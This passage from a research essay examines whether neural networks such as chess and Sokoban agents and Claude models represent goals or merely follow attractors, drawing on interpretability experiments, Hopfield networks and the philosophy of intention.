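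Taufeeque and colleagues describe the Sokoban network as a mesa-optimizer, the kind of learned optimizer that Hubinger and colleagues had proposed. It does compare alternative routes, which nobody has shown for a model planning a rhyme. But its internal objective differs from the one it was trained on. The training reward included a penalty of 0.1 for each step, but the values in the path channels don't reflect a route's length. The network usually prefers short routes only because they connect a box to a target first. The researchers used this to make it choose the longer of two routes. Inferring the training reward from the path channels would therefore give a slightly wrong objective.

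### Look-ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a search program. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) removed the search program and examined the network, which proposes a move from a single evaluation of the board. They used about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved but a weaker version did not. In one, White moves a knight to a square where a pawn must take it, then gives checkmate with a rook on the third move, counting both players' turns. The sacrifice makes sense only if White foresees the rook move.

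The network has a separate activation for each square of the board, so the researchers could replace one square's activation at a time with the activation from a slightly altered position. Doing this for the square where the third move would land had an unusually large effect. In layer 10, it lowered the odds of the correct first move enough to cut a 50% probability to 13%. The researchers also found an attention head that carries information from this square back to the square of the first move. Removing that connection greatly reduced the odds of the correct move in more than a tenth of the puzzles. A probe predicted the third move's destination with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on an untrained copy of the network.

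The evidence therefore shows both that the future move can be decoded from the network and that it influences an earlier move, as backward planning requires. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found weaker signs of look-ahead to the fifth and seventh moves. The network also considers more than one line of play, and disrupting the squares involved in one line often made it choose another. But the results depend heavily on the type of puzzle. The opponent's replies can also be decoded, but patching gave no clear evidence that the network uses them.

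In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, a later study, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) show that a genuine plan can still mislead an observer. They converted the activations after each layer into a choice of move and found thousands of puzzles in which a middle layer gave the right move but the final output was wrong. Nearly half of these puzzles ended in checkmate. The look-ahead was working normally, since probes could decode the third move and removing the connection that carries it made the correct first move less likely. But the last layers favour safe play, and in these puzzles they replaced the winning move, often a sacrifice, with a quieter one.

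When Sandmann and colleagues steered the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had been getting wrong. They also ran the search that produces the network's training examples, and it strongly favoured the correct move in these positions, so the training objective doesn't explain the failures. They probably come from a preference for safety that suits most games but not these puzzles. In such positions, someone who read only the plan would predict the wrong move, although the plan does raise the probability of the right one. The second part of the three-part test therefore needs to measure how much an encoded future affects the output compared with everything else that does.

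### What a planned rhyme lacks

In the grid, the maze and Sokoban, the target stays in place while the route changes. The edits by Bush and colleagues show this most clearly, because they forced a detour and the agent still solved the level. The "rabbit" in Claude 3.5 Haiku's couplet is much less stable. Even without intervention, the line ended in "habit" or "it" more often than in "rabbit". The sound varied less than the word, so if the couplet has a fixed target, it is probably the rhyme. A comparable test for verse would force an unexpected phrase into the middle of the line and check whether the model still reaches the rhyme.

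A system can keep heading for a fixed target without storing it between steps, by working out the route again each time. The chess network processes each position afresh, and GPT-OSS-20B is given the goal in every prompt. But when a conversation drifts towards cosmic unity, the prompt doesn't name the ending, so if a model were aiming at it, the model would have to carry the target forward in its activations or work it out again from the conversation so far.

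The systems were also trained differently. The maze network and the Sokoban agents were rewarded for reaching a target, so training favoured whatever internal machinery got them there, including ways around obstacles. The link is less direct for the chess network, which learned to imitate the results of an earlier model's search, as Jenner and colleagues explain. Training did not reward Claude for reaching "rabbit" in particular. Claude chose that word for one line, and the plan had no further use once the line was finished.

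These differences also limit how well the check carries over to conversations. In the game-playing networks, researchers knew what the target was, and they knew where to look for it because the activations were laid out like the board. Conversations have no such layout to show where an ending would be represented. GPT-OSS-20B is the most similar of these systems to a model in conversation, and it is the one in which narrow interventions failed. If researchers patched single layers of a model early in a conversation and the ending stayed the same, they could not conclude that the model had no target, because patching single layers also failed to reveal a target in a model that was following an explicit instruction to reach one.

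## Would a basin of attraction leave no representation of where the text is going?

A basin of attraction can exist with or without a representation of where it leads. A language model can keep repeating a phrase even though nothing in the network represents an end point. But a Hopfield network, a simple memory network that is a textbook example of attraction, contains a quantity that shows early on which end state it will reach. Reversing that quantity sends the network to the opposite state. So finding a similar quantity in a language model wouldn't show that the model was aiming at anything. Better evidence of a goal would be that the model takes different steps to the same end when circumstances change.

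### Attractors in text and in activations

The word "attractor" covers two processes in language models. In one, a text settles into a pattern as the model adds tokens, as in the conversations that ended in cosmic unity. In the other, activations from many prompts converge as they pass through the layers, before the model has written a token. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, describes these as separate clocks, one advancing with each generated token and the other with each layer.

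The word "attractor" fits activations as loosely as it fits a growing text. Its mathematical definition concerns long-run behavior, but activations pass through only 6 to about 100 layers.

The two processes are connected because the network computes its activations from the text. Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, distinguish a "vertical" path, which follows one token's activation through the layers, from a "horizontal" path, which follows the newest token's activation at one fixed layer as the text grows. When the text settles into a pattern, the horizontal path tends to settle too. In repetition loops, for example, Farid found that the activations converge on a repeating cycle. An attractor in text should therefore leave some mark on the activations. For the three-part test, it matters whether this mark appears before the text reaches the attractor, and whether it represents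 the end point or only the current state of the text.

### Paraphrases, disturbed loops and debates

Most of the evidence for attractors comes from the text alone. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had eight models paraphrase 1,000 English sentences, then paraphrase the paraphrases, and so on for 15 rounds. Although many wordings were possible, the texts fell into a two-step cycle in which each paraphrase resembled the one from two rounds earlier.

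The score for this two-round cycle is 1 minus the average edit distance between each paraphrase and the one two rounds before it, so a perfect cycle scores 1. Llama3-70B scored 0.60, GPT-4o 0.81 and Qwen2.5-7B 0.86. The score would also be high if all the paraphrases were alike, but those from odd rounds clearly formed one group and those from even rounds another.

The cycle persisted when the researchers chose one of four prompts at random each round, and when they alternated between four different models. Each model received only the latest paraphrase, so no activation could carry a destination from one round to the next. Wang and colleagues suggest that the cycle arises because paraphrasing is reversible. If one sentence is a good paraphrase of another, the reverse is also true, so the model can easily go back. Other reversible tasks also produced cycles, with scores from 0.65 for making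 informal text formal to 0.87 for translating back and forth. The researchers measured edit distances and the probabilities that models gave to the texts, but not activations.

Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, tested how hard it is to redirect a settled text. In the main experiments, GPT-4o mini continued its own output for 30 steps, and at one step Kaplanski inserted text written to look like a natural continuation. A separate procedure turned the texts into numerical vectors and sorted them into clusters. With about 40 inserted tokens, half of the runs ended in a different cluster from an undisturbed run of the same prompt. But two undisturbed runs also ended in different clusters about 35% of the time, and the insertion never raised that rate by more than about 32 percentage points.

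How often inserted text caused a lasting change depended on how much text the loop kept. When the model saw only the last 12,000 characters, inserting 400 tokens pushed the text out of its original cluster and kept it out in about 36% of runs. This rose to about 50% when the model saw the whole history, and to 75 to 80% when the insertion was 1,500 tokens long. In the runs with the 12,000-character limit, the inserted text had usually dropped out of the model's view before the final step. The strength of the attractor therefore depends partly on the program that decides what the model reads.

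The debates that Ko and Geiping studied are closer to open conversation. Pairs of models discussed 20 controversial topics for 20 turns each. When copies of the same model debated each other, their replies started in a shared region and then moved to an area typical of that model. Repeated runs of selected debates ended in similar places, and the pattern was much the same when the models had no assigned side.

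The score Ko and Geiping use to show that these areas are separate is less convincing. It divides the average squared distance between two models' endpoints by the spread of one model's endpoints, and they treat any value above 1 as separation. But that average includes the spread of both sets of endpoints, so the score cannot fall below 1. Two sets with the same centre and spread would score 2, and four of the eight reported scores are below 2.

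Debates between different models are more informative about aims. On average, the two models' endpoints were 23.6% closer together than when each model debated itself. GPT-4.1 nano moved about two thirds of the way towards its partner's usual endpoint, while Claude Haiku moved only about a quarter of the way. If GPT-4.1 nano had been aiming for its own usual endpoint, it would probably have stayed closer to it. This is weak evidence against a goal, since a model might aim for different endpoints with different partners. Ko and Geiping say that they track the debates in "latent space", but the vectors come from a separate model that reads the finished replies, so they don't measure the debaters' activations.

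*Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) compares a model's activations in runs where it answered correctly with those in runs where it made something up. Both kinds of run started with identical activations and separated when the sampling program picked different first tokens. The activations before that choice therefore could not have encoded which answer would follow.

The researchers then patched activations between the two kinds of run. They had to patch over several steps to get the model back to the correct answer. They attribute this to later layers absorbing a single disturbance. Another possible reason is that the wrong token stays in the text, where the model reads it again at every later step.

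### How a repetition loop keeps going

The clearest known attractor in text is a repetition loop, in which a model writes the same phrase again and again. Loops are common when a model always picks the most likely token. Farid tested two small models, GPT-2 and Pythia-160M, and each fell into a loop within 320 tokens on 37 of 40 prompts. The repeated passage was typically 22 or 23 tokens long.

Copying heads, usually called induction heads, explain much of this. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) uses the sequence A B C A B, which the model should continue with C. In a small two-layer model, the procedure is:

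1. An attention head in the first layer adds information to each position about the token before it, so the position of C now contains information about B.
2. At the second B, an induction head in the next layer looks for an earlier position that followed a B, and finds C.
3. The head copies C, which makes C more likely as the next token.

After the model writes C, the same procedure finds the A that followed an earlier C. Each copied token sets up the next copy, and no head needs to represent the whole loop or where it leads.

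A loop also gets harder to leave as it continues. Farid measured the gap between the score of the token that continues the loop and the score of its strongest rival. A model samples tokens at a temperature *T*, which sets how much randomness it allows, and the rival's probability relative to the loop token is

exp(−gap / *T*)

In GPT-2, the smallest gap within a repetition had a median of 0.36 in the second repetition, 2.33 in the sixth and 3.63 in the twentieth. At a temperature of 1, these gaps make the rival about 70% as likely as the loop token in the second repetition, 10% in the sixth and less than 3% in the twentieth. In most loops the gap eventually levels off, so a model that could write forever would leave the loop at some point.

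Adding randomness does not remove the cause of the repetition. When Farid raised the temperature whenever GPT-2 entered a loop, the share of texts with exact loops fell from 68% to 6%, but 94% of the texts were still repetitive. The earlier copies remained in the context, where the model could still draw on them. *LoopGuard* (2026) instead intervenes in the cache, which stores what attention needs from the earlier text.

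The sampling program can make a loop impossible to leave. Many programs discard unlikely tokens before choosing, for instance by keeping only the most likely ones that together reach 90% of the probability. If the token that continues the loop has at least 90% of the probability, no alternative remains. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (Chen and Wang, 2026) tested eleven models on passages that repeated up to 200 times. With the 90% rule, the model had no way out during the last ten repetitions in 71% to 100% of the passages, depending on the test. Without the rule, the model always had some chance of leaving. Because the sampling program helps keep such a loop closed, a search of the model's activations would find only part of the cause.

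Copying heads are not the whole mechanism either. *Repetitions are not all alike* (Mahaut and Franzon, 2025) compared loops that Pythia-1.4B fell into after ordinary sentences with loops induced by putting the phrase in the prompt twice. The model wrote the same tokens in both cases. Two attention heads promoted the loop in both, but a third did so strongly only in the spontaneous loops, and a fourth only in the induced ones. Most heads contributed a little to the spontaneous loops, while a few heads made repetition less likely in the induced ones.

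In this case, partly different mechanisms produced identical text. In the spontaneous loops, the two shared heads became most active only after about two repetitions, so copying may take over a loop that something else started.

Some loops don't repeat the exact words. At a low temperature, Qwen3-0.6B, a small reasoning model, kept returning to the same step of a maths problem in slightly different words. Farid reports that it ran out of space on 13 of 18 problems. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) finds that such loops in reasoning models often begin when the model gets stuck. It traces them to tokens the model is very uncertain about, which become unusually frequent as the repetition starts and take up much of the model's attention.

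### Applying the three-part test to a loop

*Repetition Neurons* (2024) uses the example "a b c d e c d e c d e", after which the model should write "c". Suppose that copying heads alone sustain this loop. At the last "e", a probe could predict that "d" comes two tokens later. It could also predict the token 200 places later, because the prediction requires only the repeated phrase and the current position in it. The activations therefore encode future text by encoding past text.

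If researchers replace the activations at every earlier "d" with those from a text that has "f" there, the model should write "c f e" instead of "c d e". The edit changes a later word, so the loop appears to pass the second part of the test. But the edited activations represent a word the model has already read. Nainani and colleagues count a feature as planning only if the later token is absent from the prompt, so their criteria would exclude this case.

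The loop fails the third part. Because the model copies each token from its earlier occurrence, the word before the target is "c" whether the target is "d" or "f", and nothing earlier in the text changes to lead up to the new word. This prediction assumes pure copying, and the spontaneous loops in Mahaut and Franzon might not match it as closely.

Loops can also involve a feature that causally affects the text without representing a destination. *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective* (2025) identifies features that make a model more repetitive when researchers switch them on, especially in GPT-2 small. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes neurons in the middle layers that detect a repeating pattern and neurons in the top layers that continue it. Such a feature represents that the text is repeating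 itself, but not which word or phrase the text is heading for.

A gradual drift is harder to tell from an aim. Suppose a feature for gratitude becomes active at turn five of a conversation between two copies of Claude, and gratitude grows through feedback until the spiritual ending. Strengthening the feature would probably bring the ending sooner, and weakening it might prevent the ending. The turns in between would also change and would seem to lead up to the new ending. The feature would meet the second and third parts of the test. Whether it met the first would depend on whether it represented the gratitude already in the text or the ending still to come, and the same feature might fit both descriptions.

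### An attractor that passes the test

A Hopfield network shows the same problem in a form simple enough to calculate. Take ten units, each with a value of +1 or −1, and one stored pattern ξ that lists a value for each unit. The connection between units *i* and *j* has the weight

*w*ᵢⱼ = ξᵢξⱼ / 10

To update unit *i*, the network multiplies the current value *s*ⱼ of every unit by the corresponding weight, adds up the results, and sets unit *i* to the sign of the total. The total simplifies to

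Σ *w*ᵢⱼ*s*ⱼ = ξᵢ × (Σ ξⱼ*s*ⱼ / 10) = ξᵢ*m*

Here *m* is the overlap between the network's current state and the stored pattern. It is the number of matching units minus the number of mismatched ones, divided by ten.

Flipping three of the stored pattern's ten units leaves seven that match, so the overlap *m* is (7 − 3) / 10 = 0.4. Each unit then receives a total input of 0.4ξᵢ, which has the same sign as ξᵢ, so updating a unit sets it to its value in the pattern. If the network updates one unit at a time, the overlap rises from 0.4 to 0.6, 0.8 and 1 as the three wrong units change back. The formula is exact only if each unit also has a connection to itself. Hopfield networks usually leave that connection out, but the network ends in the same state either way.

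The sign of *m* determines where the network goes from any of its 1,024 possible states.

| Units flipped | Overlap *m* | Number of states | End state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 1.0 to 0.2 | 386 | Stored pattern |
| 5 | 0 | 252 | Undecided |
| 6 to 10 | −0.2 to −1.0 | 386 | Opposite pattern |

A linear probe with the weights ξᵢ/10 computes the overlap exactly, before the network reaches its end state. Researchers can also steer the network by subtracting 0.8ξ from the state with three flipped units, which changes the overlap from 0.4 to −0.4. Each unit then receives an input of −0.4ξᵢ, and the network goes to the opposite pattern, so the edit changes every step on the way as well as the end state.

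On a loose reading, this network passes all three parts of the test, although it only falls into the nearer of two attractors. A basin of attraction can leave a causally active trace of its end state. If researchers counted every such trace as an aim, they would mistake attractors for goals.

One could reply that the Hopfield network has a target because its weights contain the pattern. The ball in the valley has nothing comparable. But if that counts as a target, then a system can represent its end state and still be merely drawn to it, as the Hopfield network is, without comparing any alternatives.

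### Attention as retrieval

The example is relevant to language models because attention works in a similar way. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) sets out a result by Ramsauer and colleagues that one update of a modern, continuous Hopfield network is the same calculation as one layer of attention. At each position, attention computes a query *q* and compares it with a key *k*ⱼ from each position it can read. It then outputs a weighted average of the values *v*ⱼ at those positions:

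output = Σ softmax(β *q*·*k*ⱼ) *v*ⱼ

The query corresponds to the Hopfield network's current state, the keys correspond to its stored patterns, and each product *q*·*k*ⱼ is a kind of overlap. The number β determines how strongly the best match dominates. Unlike a Hopfield network, which stores its patterns in its weights, attention uses its weights to compute the keys from the current text.

An induction head in a repetition loop does a retrieval of this kind. In the sequence A B C A B, the query at the second B matches the key at C best. Researchers can read this match from the attention scores, and changing it should change the next token. So even a copying loop has something like the overlap, but the match is with a past token that the head is about to copy.

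A head also doesn't settle into an attractor by itself. *Stochastic Attention via Langevin Dynamics on the Modern Hopfield Energy* (2026) describes each head as taking a single step down an energy landscape. One step is enough to retrieve a pattern if the stored patterns differ clearly. Retrieval repeats through the text, because the sampling program adds the retrieved token and the next retrieval starts from the longer text.

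### Concept attractors across layers

In *Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications*, Chytas and Singh (2026) look for attractors in the activations within one run of the network. They gave Llama 3.1 8B different questions about the same subject, such as "Who is Gandalf the Grey?" and a question about Mount Doom. The questions had few words in common, but by layer 24 their activations were close together and separate from those for questions about Harry Potter or Star Wars. Programming languages formed such clusters in layer 19, and books in layer 18.

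To find out what a cluster represents, Chytas and Singh averaged its activations and converted the average into token scores. For Harry Potter, the top tokens included "Hogwarts", "wizard" and the pound sign. Some of the top tokens for these fictional worlds did not occur in the prompts. A probe for later words might therefore succeed here, since an answer about Harry Potter may well mention Hogwarts. But the cluster represents the subject of the question the model has just read, which makes related words likely even if the model has not chosen any of them as a target.

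The clusters have practical uses. In one experiment, the researchers stored the average activation for each of several fictional authors and blocked answers whose activations came too close to one of these averages. On the hardest version of the task, the model's usefulness score on other questions fell only from 62.7 to 61.3. The researchers also intervened on the clusters to translate between programming languages and to reduce false statements. These activations are therefore informative and can affect the output, but the interventions change what the text is about, which is different from making it lead up to a later state.

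The clusters also may not be attractors. Chytas and Singh conjecture that the layers act together as a contractive map, which brings any two points closer together each time it is applied. The clusters alone don't establish this, and Farid's measurements on two small Pythia models don't fit it well. Each layer stretched small differences more in some directions than in others. Training increased the largest stretch, and the layers together also stretched small differences. Questions about the same subject could still come together in other directions, and Llama 3.1 8B is a much larger model, so it may behave differently.

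The clusters also provide little evidence about attractors in text, because activations for *The Lord of the Rings* gather in the same region whether the conversation is about to stay on the subject or leave it. To connect clusters to attractors, researchers would have to show that having activations in a subject's region at one turn makes the text return to that subject after an interruption.

### Closeness to the end, or a choice of steps?

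The first two parts of the test, encoding and causation, do not separate aims from attractors. Requiring the later state to be new to the text rules out copying loops, but a Hopfield-like trace can still pass. The third part is more useful if researchers make it stricter by keeping the represented end the same, changing the circumstances, and checking whether the model chooses different steps to reach that end.

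The overlap in the Hopfield network would fail this stricter test. Suppose only unit 1 is wrong, so the overlap is 0.8, and an outside rule prevents unit 1 from changing while unit 2 is right. The network could complete the pattern only by making unit 2 wrong, correcting unit 1, and then correcting unit 2. The overlap would go from 0.8 to 0.6, back to 0.8, and then to 1. But a positive overlap makes every update set a unit to its value in the pattern, so the network never makes unit 2 wrong and the overlap stays at 0.8.

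The overlap measures how much the current state resembles the end, but it does not account for obstacles. *h*(*x*), the chance of reaching the end from the current state, can rise even when a step makes the state less like the end. *Predictive Associative Memory* (2026) points out a related limit of Hopfield networks, which store each memory as a separate attractor and store no paths from one memory to another.

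The game-playing networks did better. The chess network sacrificed a knight to deliver checkmate two turns later, although losing a piece normally makes a position worse. When Bush and colleagues edited the Sokoban agent's plan, it took a longer route and still got every box onto a target. A trace that only measured closeness to the end would not explain these steps.

The evidence from text is less complete. When Lindsey and colleagues injected "rabbit" into different poems, Claude 3.5 Haiku led up to the word in ways that suited each poem. This looks like a choice of steps, but a growing pull towards rabbits might produce similar lines, because a language model fits every word to its context anyway.

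The article task avoids this problem because "an" depends on the sound of the next word, not on anything about accounting. Researchers could make the task stricter by getting the model to put "good" before the noun. The accountant feature should then stop favouring "an", and the model should write "a good accountant". If the feature still favoured "an", it would look more like a fixed association than part of a plan.

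A similar experiment is possible with the two copies of Claude. Suppose researchers found an activation at turn five that predicted the spiritual ending, and editing it changed the ending. They could then give one copy a short task to finish first. If the activation only measured how spiritual the conversation already was, the task should weaken it, and the conversation would return to the subject only if the earlier feedback started again. If the activation represented an ending the model was working towards, it should persist during the task, and the model should write in a way that leads back to the subject, for example by finishing the task quickly or connecting it to consciousness. In that case, suppressing the activation during the task should make those steps less common.

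## Is a represented future word a forecast or an aim?

The experiments so far don't establish whether a represented future word is a forecast or an aim. A network that only estimates how its text will probably end will also choose words that suit that ending, so it can pass all three parts of the test. To distinguish them, researchers would have to push the text away from the expected ending. A forecast should then weaken, whereas an aim should persist and lead to a new route to the same ending.

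It is hard to tell whether a represented future word is a forecast or an aim because people wrote most of the training data, and people plan what they write. Someone who means to end a line with "rabbit" chooses the earlier words to fit, so a network can predict the line better if it infers the intended ending. When the same network writes a poem, its representation of "rabbit" may still be a prediction of a writer's plan, even though no such writer exists.

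### How a guess about the ending shapes the line

The probability of the next word is an average of its probabilities under each possible ending, weighted by how likely each ending is:

*P*(next) = Σ *P*(ending) *P*(next | ending)

This is a basic rule of probability, so it holds whether or not a network calculates it. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (Yan, Zhu and Sanborn, 2026) uses a version of the rule that averages over whole continuations as its account of how models plan.

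Suppose "rabbit" has probability 0.6 and "habit" 0.4. The word "like" comes next with probability 0.5 if the line will end in "rabbit", and 0.1 if it will end in "habit". Then

*P*("like") = 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.34

If the sampling program picks "like", the probability of "rabbit" rises to

0.6 × 0.5 / 0.34 = 0.88

Once "like" has been drawn, most of the following words will suit "rabbit", and each one that does makes "rabbit" more likely still. This random draw nearly commits the line to "rabbit", although nothing in the calculation favours one ending over the other. In 1,000 such lines, 340 would continue with "like", and 300 of these would end in "rabbit". Of the other 660, another 300 would end in "rabbit". The total is 600, which matches the network's initial estimate.

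Suppose researchers suppress "rabbit" in this network, as Lindsey and colleagues did in Claude 3.5 Haiku. All the weight moves to "habit", the probability of "like" falls from 0.34 to 0.1, and the line ends in "habit". The network represented an ending that the text had not reached, and editing that representation changed both the ending and the words before it. The network therefore meets the three-part test for aiming at "rabbit", even though it only infers.

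A different network could pick one ending at the start of each line and stick to it. If it picked "rabbit" 60% of the time, it would write the same lines as often as the forecaster does, but it would represent only one ending for each line. Haiku looks more like the forecaster in this respect, because "rabbit" and "habit" were both active at the newline. But a person with a definite aim, such as finishing on a rhyme, may also keep two words in mind.

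Yan and colleagues tested whether a model's expectations become more definite as it writes. They asked Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B for lists of 60 random adult heights, and used the activations at each comma to predict the number eight tokens later. The predictions improved along the list, until they explained nearly 80% of the variation in Llama and almost all of it in Qwen. They conclude that the models increasingly stick to a plan. However, the models always wrote the most likely token, which often leads to repetition, and a repetitive list is easy to predict even if the model has no plan. The researchers also did not change any activations.

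A model can go wrong by treating its own words as evidence. *Shaking the foundations* (2021) shows that a sequence model used to choose actions can mistake those actions for evidence about its task. For example, a model imitating an expert who knows which of two doors is safe might open one at random, then infer from its own choice that the door was safe. The proposed remedy is to treat each action as an intervention, which reveals nothing about the task except through its effects. In a poem the mistake does little harm, because no hidden fact makes "rabbit" the right ending, and a model that infers the line will end in "rabbit" then writes that ending.

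### Direction of fit

Philosophers often distinguish beliefs from aims by their direction of fit, meaning what should change when there is a mismatch. We should change a belief to match the world, but change the world to match an aim. Thompson (1998), in *Intention*, describes an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, in which a shopper fills a basket from a list while a detective follows and writes down what goes into it. If both lists say butter but the basket contains margarine, the detective should correct the list, while the shopper should correct the basket.

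The two lists could be identical, so their content doesn't show which is which, and the calculation behind them may not either. *Perception vs action* discusses predictive coding, a theory that explains both perception and action in terms of the brain's predictions. Even if the computations are the same, perception changes the prediction to fit the world, while action keeps the prediction fixed as a target and changes the world to fit it.

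When a model reads someone else's poem, its representation of a future word is a forecast, so its representation of "rabbit" should fade if the writer moves toward a different word. When the model writes the poem itself, representing "rabbit" as a coming word makes "rabbit" more likely, so the representation and the text usually end up matching. We need cases where they don't match to tell whether the representation changes to fit the text, as a forecast would, or the text changes to fit the representation, as it would with an aim.

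Some philosophers would say that a self-fulfilling expectation is already close to an intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) describes David Velleman's early view that intentions are self-fulfilling expectations motivated by a desire for their fulfilment. Michael Bratman objected that if people had a general tendency to do what they expect of themselves, then expecting to trip over a step would motivate them to trip.

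People don't seem to choose their words by predicting what they will say, but language models may. If a story introduces a character as a terrible speller, the network will predict misspellings and then write them, by the same process that could produce "rabbit". The character isn't trying to misspell anything, and there is no reason to think the network is. So a forecast doesn't become an aim just because it brings about the predicted word.

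Anscombe also held that when people fail to do what they intend, the mistake is usually in what they did, not in what they judged. This suggests a way to tell a forecast from an aim when a line ends in "habit" although "rabbit" was the favourite. If "rabbit" was a 60% forecast, nothing went wrong, since such forecasts fail 40% of the time. If it was an aim, the line failed to achieve it, and a model with room to continue might try to work "rabbit" in later.

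A representation can also have both directions of fit. In the philosopher Ruth Millikan's example, a bee's dance represents where the nectar is and directs other bees to fly there. The "rabbit" features could have a similar double role. If they do, the useful question is how strongly they persist despite contrary evidence.

### What pretraining rewards

In pretraining, the first stage of a language model's training, the network predicts text that already exists. At each position, training penalises it more heavily the less probability it gave to the actual next token. The network then gets that token as input, whatever it predicted, which is called teacher forcing. Because its predictions have no effect on the text, it can't steer towards an ending that would make later predictions easier.

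The network does best by giving each word its true probability. In the example, that is 0.34 for "like", which gives an average penalty of 0.641, measured with natural logarithms. A network that raised "like" to 0.5 to favour "rabbit" would have an average penalty of 0.693, and nothing later in the line would offset the increase.

Pretraining therefore rewards good guesses about endings but not attempts to bring them about. This is a reason to treat a represented word as a forecast unless there is evidence of something more. The reason isn't conclusive, because the network never continues its own text during pretraining, and a mechanism it learned for prediction could behave differently when it does.

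### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

Pretraining doesn't reward steering, but it can reward preparing for later words. Later positions can read earlier activations, so training adjusts what the network computes at one word to reduce its errors at later ones. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two ways an activation could come to contain information about later text. In pre-caching, the network computes information because it will help with later tokens, even though it is useless for the next one. In the breadcrumbs case, the information that helps with the next token also happens to help with later ones.

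Wu and colleagues trained "myopic" models to measure pre-caching. These models can still read earlier activations, but training doesn't adjust an earlier activation to reduce a later error. If a myopic model does much worse than a normal one, pre-caching must matter for the task.

The first experiment used an artificial task in which computing ahead should matter a great deal. Each position contains a random number *x*, and the model must output either that number or the sum of sin(10*x*) over the previous ten positions. Calculating ten sines at once is hard for a small network, but it can calculate one at each position and add them up when the total is needed. Normal models learned to do this. When the total was needed 30% of the time, their error was 0.003, compared with 1.03 for myopic models and 1.26 for a model that always answered zero.

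The difference was much smaller on ordinary text, where a normal GPT-2 model had a loss, or average prediction error, of 3.28 and a myopic one had 3.40. A version that could not read earlier positions scored 5.33, so the myopic model was still making good use of breadcrumbs. The myopic model did better than the normal one at the start of a text, where it could devote all its computation to the next token. Wu and colleagues also found that pre-caching became more important in larger models, up to the largest they tested, which had 2.8 billion parameters.

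Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, found a larger difference in tiny models trained on children's stories, where the normal models had a loss of 2.53 and the myopic ones 3.29. But probes could read parts of speech and grammatical relations about equally well from both, so simple syntax didn't require pre-caching in these models.

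Rofin and colleagues also describe a third source of seemingly useless information. A network uses the same weights at every position, so a calculation it learned because it helps at one position will also run at others. A feature for a later word could therefore appear at the newline without being useful there.

Rofin and colleagues asked whether the features in Gemma 2 2B that help to predict later tokens are the pre-cached ones. For each feature, they compared how much deleting it changed the predictions for later tokens with how much it changed the prediction for the next one. They also trained a simple predictor of tokens up to five places further ahead. It relied less on features that mainly affected later predictions than on those that mainly affected the next token, which they call strong evidence for breadcrumbs. The result may not carry over to Claude 3.5 Haiku, because it comes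 from a fairly small model and ordinary text, and Jacopin, using a patching test, found no planning of rhymes at the line break in the same model.

In the example with "like", guessing the ending improves the prediction of the next word, so the guess would be a breadcrumb. At the newline in Haiku's couplet, the next word was "His", which fits almost any ending. Representing "rabbit" there was probably of little immediate use, so it looks more like pre-caching. But pre-caching in this sense prepares the network to predict text that it can't influence during training, so evidence for it would show that the network looks ahead, not that it has an aim.

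### Training that could reward steering

Some developers add multi-token prediction, which trains the network to predict several upcoming tokens at once. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) names DeepSeek-V3 and Ling-V2 as large models that use it, and presents it as a response to the concern that teacher forcing limits long-range planning. *LightMTP* (2026) measures the trade-off by dividing the loss in next-token performance by the gain in accuracy on later tokens. That next-token performance drops at all suggests that breadcrumbs supply only part of the information a network could hold about later text.

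The effect on planning seems limited. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found that multi-token prediction only modestly reduced the short-sightedness of their small models. The training text is also still fixed, so the method rewards longer-range forecasts but not steering the text.

Reinforcement learning on a model's own output is different because an early word can affect the reward. Suppose we reward lines that end in "rabbit". Lines that continue with "like" end in "rabbit" 88% of the time, compared with 45% for other lines. Training will therefore make "like" more common, even though the word itself isn't rewarded.

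*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) credits reinforcement learning with a major advance in planning in OpenAI's o1 models. Its own analysis is a theoretical study of path-finding in networks of connected points. A model trained with policy gradient, a common form of reinforcement learning, learns a correct path for every pair of points in its training set. But its answers become less varied during training, and keep becoming less varied even after it stops making mistakes on those pairs.

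In a poem, a similar loss of variety would shrink the mixture of endings until one dominated, which would look from outside like an aim. The reward depends only on the text, so the cause could equally be a habit of writing "like". Reinforcement learning therefore makes aims more plausible, but researchers still have to look for them.

There is some evidence that later training builds on abilities from pretraining. Nainani and colleagues conclude from their coding problems that instruction tuning refined planning in Gemma-2-2B but did not create it. We would expect this if models first learn to infer where a text is going and later learn to use that inference better. But the comparison covers only one small model and doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

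### "Did you mean to say that?"

Another approach is to ask the model what it intended. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026, first published by Anthropic in 2025), Lindsey asked Claude models which word came to mind as they read a sentence, but inserted a random word, such as "bread", as the model's reply. Lindsey then asked whether the model had meant to say that or whether it was an accident. Models typically replied that it was an accident.

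Lindsey then repeated the conversation with a vector for "bread" added to the activations on the original sentence, before the inserted reply. Claude Opus 4.1 then often accepted the word as intended and invented a reason why it had come to mind. Over 50 pairs of sentences and words, injecting the matching concept reduced how often the model called the reply an accident. A comparison with unrelated concepts showed that the effect depended on the match. Injecting the matching concept after the reply, during the question about it, had no similar effect. The effect was strongest in Opus 4 and 4.1, but many other Claude models showed it to some degree.

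The vector did not work when Lindsey added it after the reply, although it should have if all it did was activate the concept of bread. The model seems to compare the word with what it represented before the word appeared. Lindsey calls the earlier representations "intentions", in quotation marks, and explains the term as a representation of the model's predicted output. That description fits a forecast as well as an aim.

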